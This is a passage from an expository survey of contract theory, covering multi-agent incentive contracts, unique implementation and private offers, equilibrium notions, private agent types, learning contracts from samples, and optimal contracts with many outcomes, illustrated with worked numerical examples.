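A firm may also have to pay all its workers the same. In the earlier example where two agents need shares of 0.15 and 0.2, this lowers the principal's profit from 0.52 to 0.48, because she has to pay both of them 0.2. In larger teams, one agent who needs a high share can raise everyone else's pay, so she may have to leave him out. Feldman reports that, for submodular functions with n agents, the highest profit without the equal-pay rule can exceed the highest profit with it by a factor that grows as ln n / ln ln n. This factor grows very slowly, since the expression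 is about 3 for a hundred agents and 5.3 for a million. Even additive functions can produce losses of this order. Allowing pay to differ by a fixed factor, such as 2, improves the principal's profit by at most a constant factor. An algorithm can find an equal-pay contract within a constant factor of the best one, and the same is true if the rule instead requires equal gains after costs.

Finally, the principal may have several projects and must decide who works on which. Each agent can join at most one project, and his cost may depend on which one he joins. Feldman describes an algorithm by Alon and colleagues that achieves a constant factor here too, with value queries for submodular functions and with both kinds of query for XOS functions. It solves a matching problem to assign agents to projects that depend mainly on one person, and uses linear programming to form teams for the rest.

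## What if the agents settle on a worse equilibrium?

So far, whenever a contract allowed several equilibria, the agents played the one the principal liked best.

Suppose two agents each have an effort cost of 0.15. The project fails if neither works, and it succeeds with probability 0.3 if one works and 0.8 if both do. When both work, each adds 0.5, so the cheapest shares are 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 each, and the principal expects to keep 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. With these shares, an agent's expected gain after costs is:

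| | Colleague works | Colleague idles |
|---|---|---|
| He works | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| He idles | 0.09 | 0 |

If an agent's colleague idles, the agent should idle too, so both idling is also an equilibrium, and it leaves the principal with nothing. If the colleague works, the agent does equally well by working or idling, so idling is never worse for him than working. Raising both shares to 0.31 makes working the better choice when the colleague works, but even at that share an agent should work only if he is at least 92% sure that his colleague will.

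The usual assumption has some merit because the agents also prefer the equilibrium in which both work. According to *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency*, no group of agents can gain by jointly abandoning the principal's chosen equilibrium under her best contract. But agents who cannot talk to each other, or do not trust each other, may still end up idle. Some economists therefore require *unique implementation*, meaning that the efforts the principal wants must be the only equilibrium.

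This requirement gives the principal no reason to pay for failure, because subtracting the failure payment from what she pays in either outcome leaves every equilibrium unchanged. If she chooses among offers at random, she can make the same subtraction in each one. She can do better only by changing how she sets and presents the shares.

If the agents' efforts are substitutes, the principal hardly needs to change anything, because a share that gets an agent to work when all his colleagues work also gets him to work when some of them don't. Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, gives a short proof that the cheapest shares for unique implementation are the usual ones, each agent's cost divided by his marginal contribution. Here and in the rest of this section, the principal has to add a tiny amount to each share to break ties. The difficulty arises when the agents' efforts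 are complements.

### Unequal pay for identical agents

To rule out the equilibrium in which both agents idle, the principal must make at least one of them willing to work alone. A lone worker adds 0.3 to the probability of success, so he needs a share of 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. His colleague, knowing this agent will work, needs a share of only 0.3. Together they take 0.8 of the reward, so the principal expects to keep 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, half of what she expected when she could pick the equilibrium. If she gave both agents 0.5, she would keep nothing.

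The principal therefore pays two identical agents differently for the same work. Winter (2003) discovered this effect in *Incentives and Discrimination* and proved that the principal has to pay every agent a different amount if and only if the technology has increasing returns to scale, meaning that each additional worker adds more than the one before.

When the agents' efforts are complements, the cheapest public shares always come from ranking the agents. The first agent's share is large enough that he would work even if no one else did, the second's is large enough that he would work if only the first did, and so on down the ranking. All the agents therefore work, whatever they expect of each other at the start.

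She cannot avoid such a ranking. If everybody idling is not an equilibrium, some agent must be willing to work alone. With complements, that agent will not want to stop, so if his working alone is not an equilibrium either, another agent must be willing to join him. Repeating this argument ranks all the agents.

Winter also finds that tiny differences between agents can lead to large differences in pay. If agent 2's cost is 0.151 instead of 0.15, the cheapest ranking puts agent 1 first, with a share of 0.5, and agent 2 second, with a share of 0.302. This difference of less than 1% in cost means agent 1 earns about 66% more than agent 2.

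Unique implementation can also lead the principal to hire fewer agents. If effort costs 0.16, hiring both agents with public shares earns her about 0.117, while hiring only one earns her 0.14. If she could pick the equilibrium, she would hire both and expect to earn 0.288.

The loss can be much greater in larger teams. For example, a project might need five tasks to succeed, each with probability 0.8 if its agent works, at a cost of 0.003, and 0.2 if he idles. If the principal can pick the equilibrium, each agent needs 1.2% of the reward to work, and she expects to keep about 0.31 of the reward. But if the other four idle, an agent's work raises the chance of success by less than 0.001, so he would need more than three times the entire reward. With public shares, she cannot afford to rule out idleness, so she hires nobody.

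### Private offers

Winter's principal makes her offers in public. In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020), she makes them in private. Each agent knows his own share and the distribution from which the principal draws the offers, but not his colleague's share.

Suppose the principal offers agent 1 a share of either 0.5 or 0.3, with equal probability. Agent 2 does not know which, but he knows that an agent with 0.5 will work. He therefore expects his effort to add at least 0.5 half the time and at least 0.3 otherwise, which is at least 0.4 on average. A share of 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 is enough to make him work. Knowing this, agent 1 also works when he gets only 0.3. The shares total 0.775 on average, instead of 0.8, so the principal expects to keep 0.18.

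She can do better with random, private offers. Suppose she numbers her offers from 1 to 11, picks two neighboring numbers at random, and randomly assigns one to each agent. Offer 1 carries a share of 0.5, offer 11 a share of 0.3, and all the others 0.375. An agent with offer 1 works whatever his colleague does. An agent with offer 2 knows that his colleague has offer 1 or offer 3, with equal probability, so he expects to add at least 0.4 and works too. The same reasoning then applies to offer 3, and so on up to offer 10. An agent with offer 11 knows that his colleague has offer 10 and will work, so a share of 0.3 is enough to make him work too.

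In this scheme, the agents together receive 0.755 of the reward on average, and the principal expects to keep 0.196. With more numbers, the extreme offers become rarer. In the limit, each agent almost always gets 0.375, and her profit approaches 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Halac and colleagues prove that no scheme that guarantees effort and tells each agent his own share can earn her more.

Uncertainty saves money because the share an agent requires falls quickly at first as he becomes more confident that his colleague will work, and then more slowly. An agent who expects to work alone needs a share of 0.5, and one who expects his colleague to work too needs 0.3, for an average of 0.4. If both agents think the two cases are equally likely, each needs only 0.375.

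Private offers also remove the pay gap between identical agents. Halac and colleagues prove that the principal's best scheme gives them the same share. Small cost differences no longer affect pay much. With costs of 0.15 and 0.151, the shares approach 0.3756 and 0.3769, and the agent with the higher cost earns slightly more. Keeping the ranking uncertain saves money until one agent's cost is about 2.8 times the other's.

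In the five-task project, each agent's share approaches 4.6%, and the principal can keep about 0.25. With public offers, she would hire nobody. But the agents as a group can lose from secrecy. In the two-agent example, their combined share falls from 0.8 to 0.75.

The scheme requires a lot of trust among the agents. An agent with offer 9 works only because he trusts that an agent with offer 8 will work, who in turn trusts an agent with offer 7, and so on down to offer 1. The scheme also depends on secrecy. Halac and colleagues show that if agents can prove to one another what they were offered, there is an equilibrium in which they all do so, and the principal earns no more than she could with public offers. They suggest that this is one reason many American employers forbid staff to discuss pay.

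Equal pay can also return without secrecy if the principal chooses how to organize the work. Hatakeyama gives the example of two consultants who must prepare an analysis and a report. If each takes one task and the project needs both, a lone worker achieves nothing, and no share can rule out both of them idling. If each does half of both tasks, a lone worker gives the project an even chance of success, and the second worker adds as much as the first. Hatakeyama proves that the cheapest technology for a firm that needs unique implementation has this property, so identical workers get identical pay.

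Privacy does not always make pay more equal. Gan and Li (2026), in *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns*, study a single worker whose future employers judge his ability by whether his project succeeds. If effort makes the outcome more informative about ability, he gains more from success when those employers expect him to work than when they expect him to idle. A bonus large enough to make him work in the first case may then be too small in the second.

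A firm can guarantee effort most cheaply by drawing each worker's bonus at random from a range and keeping it private. Workers with the highest bonuses will work whatever future employers expect. Because future employers know that some workers have these bonuses, they give more weight to whether a worker succeeded, so lower bonuses are enough to motivate the others. Identical workers therefore receive different pay, whereas if individual offers were public, the firm would pay them all the same high bonus.

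### Why a pure equilibrium always exists

A linear contract may have a bad equilibrium, but it always has at least one pure equilibrium. Feldman explains this with a *potential function*, a single number that rises whenever an agent changes his effort to his own advantage. For a set S of working agents, it is

Φ(S) = f(S) − Σᵢ cᵢ/αᵢ,

where the sum runs over the agents in S. If agent i joins S, Φ changes by f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) − cᵢ/αᵢ. His own payoff changes by αᵢ times this amount, so the two always move in the same direction. (An agent with a positive cost and no share always idles, so he can be left out.)

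Suppose the agents change their minds one at a time, each only when he gains by it. Every change raises Φ, so they never return to an earlier set. Since there are finitely many sets, they eventually reach one that nobody wants to leave.

The set of working agents with the highest Φ is always an equilibrium. The principal can find it with one demand query in which agent i's price is cᵢ/αᵢ, but it may not be the equilibrium she wants. With shares of 0.3 in the two-agent example, each price is 0.5. Φ is then 0 if nobody works and −0.2 if one or both agents work, so the query returns the empty set. Φ is highest with both agents working only when the shares exceed 0.375, which is also the number that private offers approach.

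### Agents who randomize

The principal can sometimes earn more if the agents do not always work. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example adapted from Babaioff and colleagues. Success is worth 200, effort costs each agent 1, and the project succeeds with probability 0.9 if one of two agents works and with certainty if both do. To get both to work, the principal must promise each of them 1/0.1 = 10 if the project succeeds, which leaves her 180. Hiring only one agent earns her 179.

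Suppose instead that each agent works with probability 0.9. An agent's effort then raises the probability of success by 0.1 if his colleague works and by 0.9 if he does not. The average is 0.18, so a payment of 1/0.18, about 5.56, makes him indifferent between working and not working. The project succeeds with probability 0.972, and the principal keeps 183.6 on average. She accepts a slightly lower probability of success because each agent's effort adds more when his colleague is sometimes idle, so a smaller payment is enough to motivate him.

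This is a *mixed* equilibrium, and it is fragile. Both agents are indifferent between working and not working, so neither has a reason to work exactly 90% of the time. The same payments allow equilibria in which one agent always works and the other never does, which leave the principal only 170. *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* points out that agents who keep adjusting to one another end up in a pure equilibrium. It also proves that when at least two agents randomize under an optimal contract, some group of agents can always gain by deviating together.

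When the agents' efforts are complements, randomizing never helps. If every agent who sometimes works always worked instead, each agent's effort would add at least as much to the chance of success as before. The same shares would still be large enough to motivate them, and the project would succeed at least as often.

In a *correlated* equilibrium, the principal draws a set of workers at random and privately tells each agent what to do, and no agent gains by disobeying after hearing his instruction. A *coarse-correlated* equilibrium requires only that each agent prefer following his instructions to choosing one fixed action before he hears them. Many simple ways of learning from experience lead agents to this weaker kind of equilibrium.

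Dütting and colleagues compare the highest profit under these notions with the highest profit from a pure equilibrium:

| Success function | Most the principal can gain |
|---|---|
| Submodular or XOS | a constant factor |
| Subadditive | a factor that grows with the number of agents, between about √n and n |
| Supermodular, agents work or idle | nothing |
| Supermodular, agents with many actions | nothing from correlated equilibria, no limit for coarse-correlated ones |
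| Any monotone function | no limit, even with four agents who work or idle |

The result in the first row settles a conjecture by Babaioff and colleagues. Its proof uses the potential function. In any equilibrium for a submodular f, random or not, no agent wants to drop out, so each agent's cᵢ/αᵢ is on average no larger than what he adds. The agents' contributions add up to at most f(S), so Φ is at least zero on average.

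Doubling every share halves the terms cᵢ/αᵢ, and Φ is then on average at least half the original chance of success. The set with the highest Φ is a pure equilibrium under the new shares, so it succeeds at least half as often as the agents did before. If doubling would take too much of the reward, the principal raises the shares of only part of the team or relies on a single important agent. Dütting and colleagues show that she always keeps at least 1/112 of her original profit, however large the team.

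The unlimited gain in the fourth row deserves some suspicion. It comes from an example in which agent 1 has a cheap action and an expensive one, and agent 2 has one action. Together the three actions bring in 10 and cost 9.5. A pure equilibrium in which the agents take all three leaves the principal nothing. In a coarse-correlated equilibrium, the principal can keep about 0.16 by recommending all three actions 80% of the time and none otherwise.

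But when agent 1 is told to take both of his actions, he expects to gain nothing by obeying and 0.175 by taking only the cheap one. He obeys only because the definition requires him to decide whether to obey before he hears the recommendation.

### Random payments

The principal can also make an agent's payment depend on instructions that he does not see. In *Multi-Agent Contract Design beyond Binary Actions* (Cacciamani, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024), she draws an instruction for each agent and a payment rule that may depend on everybody's instructions. Each agent learns only his own instruction before he acts.

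In the two-agent example with a cost of 0.15, suppose that 98% of the time the principal tells both agents to work, 1% of the time she tells only agent 1, and 1% of the time she tells only agent 2. She pays an agent 49.5 if the project succeeds when she has told him alone to work, and nothing otherwise.

An agent who is told to work does not know whether his colleague has been told to work too. With probability 1/99 he is working alone, and he then succeeds with probability 0.3, so his expected pay is 49.5 × 0.3/99 = 0.15, which just covers his cost. If he idles, he gets nothing, because the project cannot succeed when his colleague is idle too. He cannot free-ride, so he earns no rent. The principal keeps about 0.493 on average, close to the whole surplus of 0.5 and far more than the 0.32 she could earn when she picked the equilibrium.

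A slightly higher payment also makes this the only equilibrium, since an agent's pay never depends on a colleague who was told to work. The scheme does better than the limit of 0.2 for private offers because Halac and colleagues require each agent to know his own share.

The principal gets closer to 0.5 if she less often tells agents to work alone and pays them more when she does. She can never reach 0.5, because if she always told both to work, she would never pay anybody. Cacciamani and colleagues prove that an optimal random contract need not exist, but that a polynomial-time algorithm can get as close as desired to the upper limit on profit. They also prove that random contracts can earn the principal arbitrarily many times more than fixed ones.

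This gain does not contradict the result about linear contracts, because that result compares contracts whose payments are not random, and the random scheme still pays nothing for failure. The gain requires a principal who can pay almost fifty times what the project is worth. It also requires agents who trust a lottery they cannot check and do not mind working unpaid nearly every time. Random payments have no such advantage with a single agent, because he cares only about the average payment.

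### Agents with many ways to work

When agents can only work or idle and their efforts are substitutes, the equilibrium is essentially unique. This changes if an agent can choose among several actions, because a colleague's idleness can then lead him to do less. Feldman describes submodular examples in which the principal earns much more in the best contract's best equilibrium than in its worst, and no contract guarantees more than the lower profit.

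The principal can limit the loss by paying the agents larger shares. Dütting and colleagues prove a "doubling lemma" in *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*: if the principal slightly more than doubles every share, the project succeeds at least half as often in any pure equilibrium under the new shares as it did in the original equilibrium. Their later work extends this to coarse-correlated equilibria, in which the project succeeds at least a quarter as often. A principal who can afford the larger shares therefore doesn't need to know which equilibrium the agents will choose, or whether they have learned to play a pure one.

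Dütting and colleagues combine these results into a polynomial-time algorithm for submodular functions. In every coarse-correlated equilibrium, the contract it produces achieves an outcome within a constant factor of the best outcome under any contract with fixed shares. If agents can only work or idle, the algorithm needs only value queries.

No such guarantee is possible for XOS functions, where one agent's work can become less useful when another agent is idle. Dütting and colleagues give examples in which every contract has a bad equilibrium, and the gap between the best and worst outcomes is large. For these teams, the principal's profit depends on whether the agents follow her suggestion.

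## Does the result survive when costs and abilities are private?

So far the principal has known the agent's abilities and costs. Suppose instead that she hires one agent from a population in which half can do the work at a cost of 0.1 and the other half at the usual cost of 0.25. In both groups, the project succeeds half the time if the agent works and never if he idles. The agent knows his own cost, which economists call his *type*, but the principal knows only how common each type is.

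A low-cost agent needs a share of 0.2 to work, and a high-cost agent needs 0.5. If the principal offers 0.2, only the low-cost half work, and she expects to keep 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If she offers 0.5, everybody works and she expects to keep 0.25. She therefore offers 0.5, although this leaves low-cost agents a rent of 0.15. If she could tell the types apart, she would keep 0.325 on average.

### One contract for every type

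Private information lowers the principal's profit but gives her no reason to pay for failure. Lemma A.1 of *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* proves this for a single agent whose type can determine both his costs and his chances of success. The types can follow any distribution, as long as each type has a free action.

Take any contract that pays t(1) after success and t(0) after failure. If t(1) is at least 1, the principal never gains anything, so she would do at least as well by offering nothing. Otherwise, she can cut the failure payment to zero and leave the success payment alone. Suppose an agent chose action a before the cut and chooses action b after it. Write p for an action's chance of success and c for its cost. Since he preferred a before and prefers b now,

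(1 − p(a)) t(0) + p(a) t(1) − c(a) ≥ (1 − p(b)) t(0) + p(b) t(1) − c(b),

p(b) t(1) − c(b) ≥ p(a) t(1) − c(a).

Adding the two lines leaves (1 − p(a)) t(0) ≥ (1 − p(b)) t(0), so b succeeds at least as often as a. The principal keeps as much from each success as before and no longer pays for failures. She does at least as well with every type, so the result holds however common each type is.

In the earlier argument, we subtracted the same amount from both payments, which left the agent's choice unchanged. Here only the failure payment falls, so the agent may work harder, which helps the principal.

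As shown earlier, finding the best linear contract for many outcomes is equivalent to finding the best contract for two. The second part of the lemma extends this to private types. If R is the largest possible reward, an action with an average reward of r becomes an action that earns R with probability r/R and nothing otherwise. For example, if R is 7, an action that earns 2 or 5 with equal probability becomes one that earns 7 half the time. This conversion works for each type separately, so it does not matter that the principal cannot tell the types apart.

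The lemma depends on the free action. When a single risk-neutral agent's type is known, an outside option gives the principal no reason to offer base pay, but it can when types are private. Suppose every agent has a cost of working of 0.1 and could earn 0.1 elsewhere. Half of them succeed with probability 0.8 if they work and half with probability 0.4, and nobody succeeds without working. A linear contract must offer a share of 0.5 to attract both types, which leaves the principal 0.3 on average. She also keeps 0.3 on average if she offers a share of 0.25 and attracts only the more able agents. A base payment of 0.1 plus a bonus of 0.25 attracts both types and leaves her 0.35. Base pay is worth the same to both types, whereas an increase in the bonus is worth twice as much to the more able agents.

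### Would a menu do better?

The principal could also offer several contracts and let each agent choose, as an insurer sells policies with different deductibles. In the example with costs of 0.1 and 0.25, she might hope to keep the 50% share for high-cost agents and give low-cost agents a cheaper contract.

A low-cost agent gains 0.15 from the 50% share, so he will accept a bonus of only 0.2 if it comes with base pay of 0.15. But high-cost agents will also choose this second contract and then idle, because they collect 0.15 without working, whereas the 50% share would only cover their costs. The principal still keeps 0.25 from each low-cost agent but loses 0.15 on each high-cost agent, so her average profit falls from 0.25 to 0.05.

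Gottlieb and Moreira prove that with two outcomes no menu earns more than the best single contract, whatever the types and however common each is. Starting from any menu, they remove every contract except the one with the largest bonus, where the bonus is the gap between the success and failure payments. Limited liability and the free action ensure that nobody quits. The principal then gains in two ways:

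- Each agent had chosen the contract that paid him most for what he was doing. If he keeps doing the same thing under the remaining contract, he cannot be paid more than before.
- The larger bonus may lead him to choose an action that succeeds more often. Each extra success brings the principal 1 and costs her only the bonus.

The second step requires a bonus of at most 1. If any contract on the menu had a larger bonus, every agent could use it to get at least the whole surplus from his best action, which would leave the principal with nothing. In the example, removing the contract with base pay saves her 0.15 on each high-cost agent. He then starts working, which raises the chance of success by 0.5. She keeps half the value of each success, so she gains another 0.25. Gottlieb and Moreira extend the proof to menus of random contracts.

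A menu of contracts can help if the principal sees effort but not type. In one example, type A's effort costs him 1 and succeeds with probability 2/3, while type B's effort costs him 2/3 and succeeds with probability 1/3. The principal requires effort and offers a choice between 1.5 for success and a flat 2/3. Type A chooses the bonus, type B chooses the flat payment, and each earns just enough on average to cover his cost. If she cannot see effort, both types take the flat payment and do not work. Assuming that idle agents never succeed, she must then promise everyone 2 for success to get both types to work.

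The argument also depends on risk neutrality, since a risk-averse agent may value the safer contract more than it costs the principal. The argument can fail, too, when agents have no free action. Gottlieb and Moreira show that a menu may then be optimal even with two outcomes.

### Why many outcomes are different

With more than two outcomes, different types of agent may need to be rewarded for different outcomes. Gottlieb and Moreira give an example in which each type's effort makes a different outcome likely. Its smallest version has three outcomes and two types. If the agent doesn't work, outcome 1 occurs half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If type A works, at a cost of 0.5, outcome 2 occurs half the time instead. If type B works, at the same cost, outcome 3 does.

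The best menu has one contract that pays 2 for outcome 2 and another that pays 2 for outcome 3. Each agent takes the contract that suits him, works, and expects to be paid 1. A single contract that gets both types to work must pay 2 for either outcome. Each agent then expects 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, because he is also paid when his work produces the outcome meant for the other type.

A single contract is still optimal if all types' efforts shift the probabilities in the same direction, a condition called *multiplicative separability*. When any agent switches from one effort to another, the probability of each outcome x must change by

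k · h(x),

where h is the same for everyone and only the number k depends on the agent's type and the two efforts. For example, whenever effort makes the worst of three outcomes less likely, 60% of the lost probability might go to the middle outcome and 40% to the best, whatever the agent's type. All types then agree on which contracts give stronger incentives. With two outcomes, this is always true, because any probability that success gains must come from failure.

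The condition is strong for more than two outcomes, but it need not hold exactly. If there are finitely many types and efforts, a single contract typically remains optimal when the probabilities nearly satisfy the condition. That contract is usually not linear, because it typically pays for only one outcome.

### When uncertainty favors linear contracts

Uncertainty about the agent can also make linear contracts more attractive when there are many outcomes. In *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts*, Alon, Dütting and colleagues (2023) study agents who choose among actions requiring different amounts of effort and privately know their cost per unit of effort. They show that linear contracts are close to optimal when the principal is uncertain enough about this cost.

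For example, suppose an agent with unit cost γ receives half the reward. He chooses the action that maximizes half the average reward minus γ times the effort. An agent with unit cost 2γ who kept the whole reward would make the same choice. The principal keeps the other half of the reward, so she earns at least half the best surplus available at a unit cost of 2γ.

If γ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum C, then 2γ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2C. Half the time 2γ is below C, and in those cases it has the same distribution as γ. The average surplus at doubled costs is therefore at least half the original average. The principal earns at least half the surplus at doubled costs, which is at least a quarter of the highest average surplus. No contract could earn her more than the whole surplus, so a 50% share guarantees at least a quarter of the best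 possible profit, however many outcomes there are.

This reasoning fails if the principal knows γ exactly, because there may be no surplus at twice the cost. A complicated contract can then earn much more than a linear one by exploiting details of the agent's options. The result also requires her to know how costs are distributed, unlike arguments based on a contract's worst case.

### Learning the share from past agents

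If the principal doesn't know how common each type of agent is, she can estimate the best share from a sample of past agents. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* assumes that she learns each sampled agent's type, meaning his costs and chances of success, so she can calculate what she would have earned from him under any contract.

A linear contract is a single number, the agent's share of the reward, so the principal can compare just the 101 whole percentages from 0% to 100%. She chooses the one with the highest average profit in her sample of past agents. Rounding the best share up to a whole percentage gives away at most another 1% of the reward and never makes an agent less likely to succeed. Rounding down could lose much more, since an agent who needs 50% will not work for 49.5%. By a standard bound on sampling error, about 10,400 past agents are enough to get within 0.05 of the best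 possible profit with 95% confidence, however many actions or types there are.

In general, the sample needed to get within ε of the best linear contract grows roughly as 1/ε², and no method can do much better. The proof of this limit uses two types of agent. One succeeds half the time without effort, and the other is the familiar agent who succeeds half the time only if he works at a cost of 0.25. Offering nothing earns the principal 0.5 from each agent of the first type and nothing from the others, while offering a share of 0.5 earns her 0.25 from every agent. The better choice depends on which type is more common. If the proportions are close to even, finding out which type is more common is as hard as detecting a slight bias in a coin.

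With m outcomes and payments between 0 and 1, the required sample grows roughly in proportion to m. A menu of K contracts needs at most about K times as large a sample as a single contract, up to logarithmic factors. If payments have no upper limit and there are at least three outcomes, no finite sample is always enough, because a contract with very large payments can cause enormous losses on a type too rare to appear in the sample. This problem does not arise with two outcomes, because the principal never needs to promise more than the reward.

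A principal rarely learns an agent's costs, even after the project ends. If she sees only how each project turned out, she takes longer to learn which contract to offer. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* compares its results with those of Zhu and colleagues, who studied this case. For linear contracts, cutting the average loss tenfold takes roughly 1,000 times as many rounds if she sees only outcomes, and 100 times as many if she also learns each agent's type, meaning his costs and abilities. For general contracts with bounded payments and ten outcomes, it can take about a trillion times as many rounds if she sees only outcomes, even if every agent has the same type.

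### Agents who hide what they can do

If a principal learns from an agent's past behavior, the agent has a reason to distort it. A salesman might underperform so that sales look hard to make, or a programmer might hide a quick way of working. In *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, the principal does not suspect that the agent has chosen which actions to reveal, and she offers the contract that would be best if he had revealed everything truthfully.

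If the principal cannot verify costs, the agent can take the whole surplus. For example, an agent who succeeds half the time at a cost of 0.25 can claim that the work costs him 0.5. The principal then believes that he needs the entire reward. She expects to earn nothing whether he works or not, and by assumption she breaks the tie in his favor. If he claims 0.49 instead, she strictly prefers to hire him but expects to keep only 0.01.

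If she can verify costs, he must perform any action he reveals at the cost he reveals. But he can still hide actions, randomize or waste effort. His best strategy is to reveal a range of success probabilities, with costs that make her indifferent between them. In this example, he chooses the costs so that she must offer a share of 1 − 0.092/y to get a success probability of y. She then keeps 0.092 at any success probability between 0.092 and 0.5, and she chooses 0.5.

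| What the principal knows | Share | Cost the agent bears | Agent's gain | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| his true options | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| what he reveals, with verified costs | 0.816 | 0.316 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| what he reveals, with unverified costs | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

With verified costs, the agent wastes 0.066 on effort to keep up the deception. His gain of 0.092 is 1/e, or about 37%, of the highest possible surplus. He can always secure at least this fraction, even when there are more than two outcomes and the principal can use any contract.

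With two outcomes, his disclosure never raises the principal's profit, and it can reduce it to an arbitrarily small fraction of what she would otherwise earn. But she keeps a minimum fraction of the highest possible surplus if his productive actions do not differ too much. If the most productive is at most L times as likely to succeed as the least productive, not counting idleness, that fraction is at least

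(1/e − 1/e²) / (ln L + 1),

or about 7% when L is 10. Total surplus falls in the example with verified costs, from 0.25 to 0.184, but in other cases disclosure raises it, because the agent can persuade her to pay for a more productive action than she would otherwise have chosen.

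## What is lost when the principal sees more than success?

Suppose a single agent runs a project that can bring in 0, 0.5 or 1, and the principal sees which. If the agent idles, these outcomes have probabilities 0.2, 0.8 and 0. If he works, at a cost of 0.1, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. His effort turns half of the 0.5 outcomes into 1s, which raises the average reward from 0.4 to 0.6.

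Under a linear contract with share α, working adds 0.2α to the agent's expected pay, so he needs a share of at least 0.5 to work. At that share the principal would keep 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 she gets by offering nothing, so her best linear contract leaves him idle. But if she pays 0.25 for the top outcome and nothing for the others, he expects 0.1 if he works and nothing if he idles, so he works and she keeps 0.5, the whole surplus.

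The subtraction argument still lets the principal remove any amount that the agent receives regardless of the outcome. With two outcomes, this leaves a single payment, which is always some share of the reward. With three outcomes, it can leave two payments, and a linear contract requires the payment for a reward of 1 to be twice the payment for a reward of 0.5. This requirement is expensive here because the middle outcome suggests idleness. A 50% share pays 0.25 for that outcome, which an idle agent reaches 80% of the time and a working agent only 40%. The principal then has to pay 0.5 for the top outcome to make work worthwhile for the agent.

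*The Complexity of Contracts*, by Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, explains that rewards in these problems are both the money the parties divide and the principal's evidence about what the agent did. A valuable outcome can still be poor evidence of effort.

### One linear program per action

The best contract for many outcomes is easy to compute with the two-step method of Grossman and Hart. Write q(a, j) for the probability of outcome j when the agent takes action a, c(a) for the action's cost, and t(j) for the payment after outcome j. To find the cheapest way to induce action a, the principal minimizes

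Σⱼ q(a, j) t(j)

subject to

Σⱼ q(a, j) t(j) − c(a) ≥ Σⱼ q(b, j) t(j) − c(b) for every other action b,

with no payment below zero. This is a *linear program*, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. She solves one for each action and then picks the most profitable action.

The rewards do not appear in the linear program and matter only when the principal compares actions. In the opening example, if the middling outcome were worth 0.9, the cheapest contract that makes the agent work would still pay 0.25 for the top outcome and nothing for the middling one.

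In Dütting and colleagues' example, from their introduction for computer scientists, the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 7. Doing nothing is free and brings in 0. A second action costs the agent 1 and brings in 1 or 7 with equal probability. A third costs 2 and brings in 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. The second action brings in 4 on average, and the principal can induce it by paying just its cost, which leaves her 3.

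To induce the third action, she must make it at least as attractive as the second. That condition simplifies to

t(7) ≥ t(1) + 3,

so every unit she pays for a reward of 1 forces her to pay another unit for a reward of 7. She therefore pays 3 for a reward of 7 and nothing for 1. This costs her 2.5 on average and leaves her 3.5 of the average reward of 6. The best linear contract leaves her only 3, whether she offers a quarter of the reward to induce the second action or half to induce the third.

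The linear programs become too large when an outcome has many parts. A firm that sells 30 products separately has more than a billion possible sales results, and a contract could set a different payment for each. *The Complexity of Contracts* studies this case, assuming that each product sells independently given the agent's action. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even with a small fixed number of actions. An algorithm can still match the optimal profit if the agent will accept slightly less than his best option. When the number of actions is not fixed, even guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the optimal profit is NP-hard.

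### Paying for evidence of effort

When the agent has only two actions, idling for free or working at a cost of c, the linear program has a simple solution. Let p be an outcome's probability if he works and q its probability if he idles. The *likelihood ratio* p/q measures how strongly the outcome points to effort. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* proves that the principal can pay only for the outcome with the highest ratio. The payment must be c/(p − q), so the agent's expected pay is

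pc/(p − q) = c / (1 − q/p).

If the outcome is four times as likely with effort as without it, the agent's expected pay is 1.33 times his cost of effort. If it is twice as likely, his expected pay is twice his cost. If it never happens without effort, as with the top outcome in the opening example, his expected pay equals his cost and he earns no rent.

Economists call the general idea the *informativeness principle* and trace it to Holmström's 1979 paper. *Luce contracts* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2024) summarizes it as the finding that optimal contracts reward results that are informative about the intended effort. In Holmström's model the agent dislikes risk, so the principal spreads his pay over many outcomes and pays more for those that are stronger evidence of effort. A risk-neutral agent does not mind a gamble, so the principal can pay him only for the outcome that is the strongest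 evidence of effort.

The principle also applies to information that has no value in itself. The agent in the earlier example succeeds with probability 0.6 if he works, at a cost of 0.2, and with probability 0.2 if he idles. The principal's best linear contract gives him half the reward and leaves her 0.3. Suppose the customer writes to praise half of the successes that follow work and never praises an idle agent. A praised success then has probability 0.3 if he works and 0 if he idles. The principal can pay two thirds for a praised success and nothing otherwise, which costs her 0.2 on average and leaves her 0.4.

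The project in this example still brings in either 1 or 0, and a contract that gives the agent a share of the reward pays the same for a praised success as for an unpraised one. A two-valued reward is therefore not enough for the result about linear contracts. The principal must also observe nothing else that bears on the agent's effort.

### When a better result earns less

With more than two actions, the optimal contract can look bizarre. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* gives an example with six possible rewards and four actions. The optimal contract pays as follows:

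| Reward | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 |

An agent who brings in 5 receives almost twice as much as one who brings in 5.1, and one who brings in 5.2, the best possible result, receives nothing. This is because the principal wants the agent to take the third action, which costs him 2. The fourth costs him 2.2 and raises the average reward by only 0.1, so the extra effort costs more than it brings in. A reward of 5.2 can occur only under the fourth action, so it proves that the agent has worked harder than she wants him to.

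The contract bases pay on the evidence and assumes that the agent can't tamper with it. As *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* notes, a salesman with such a contract would hide or cancel orders. A principal who expects this might insist on a *monotone* contract, in which the agent's pay never falls as the reward rises. This restriction raises the cost of inducing the third action above 2.04.

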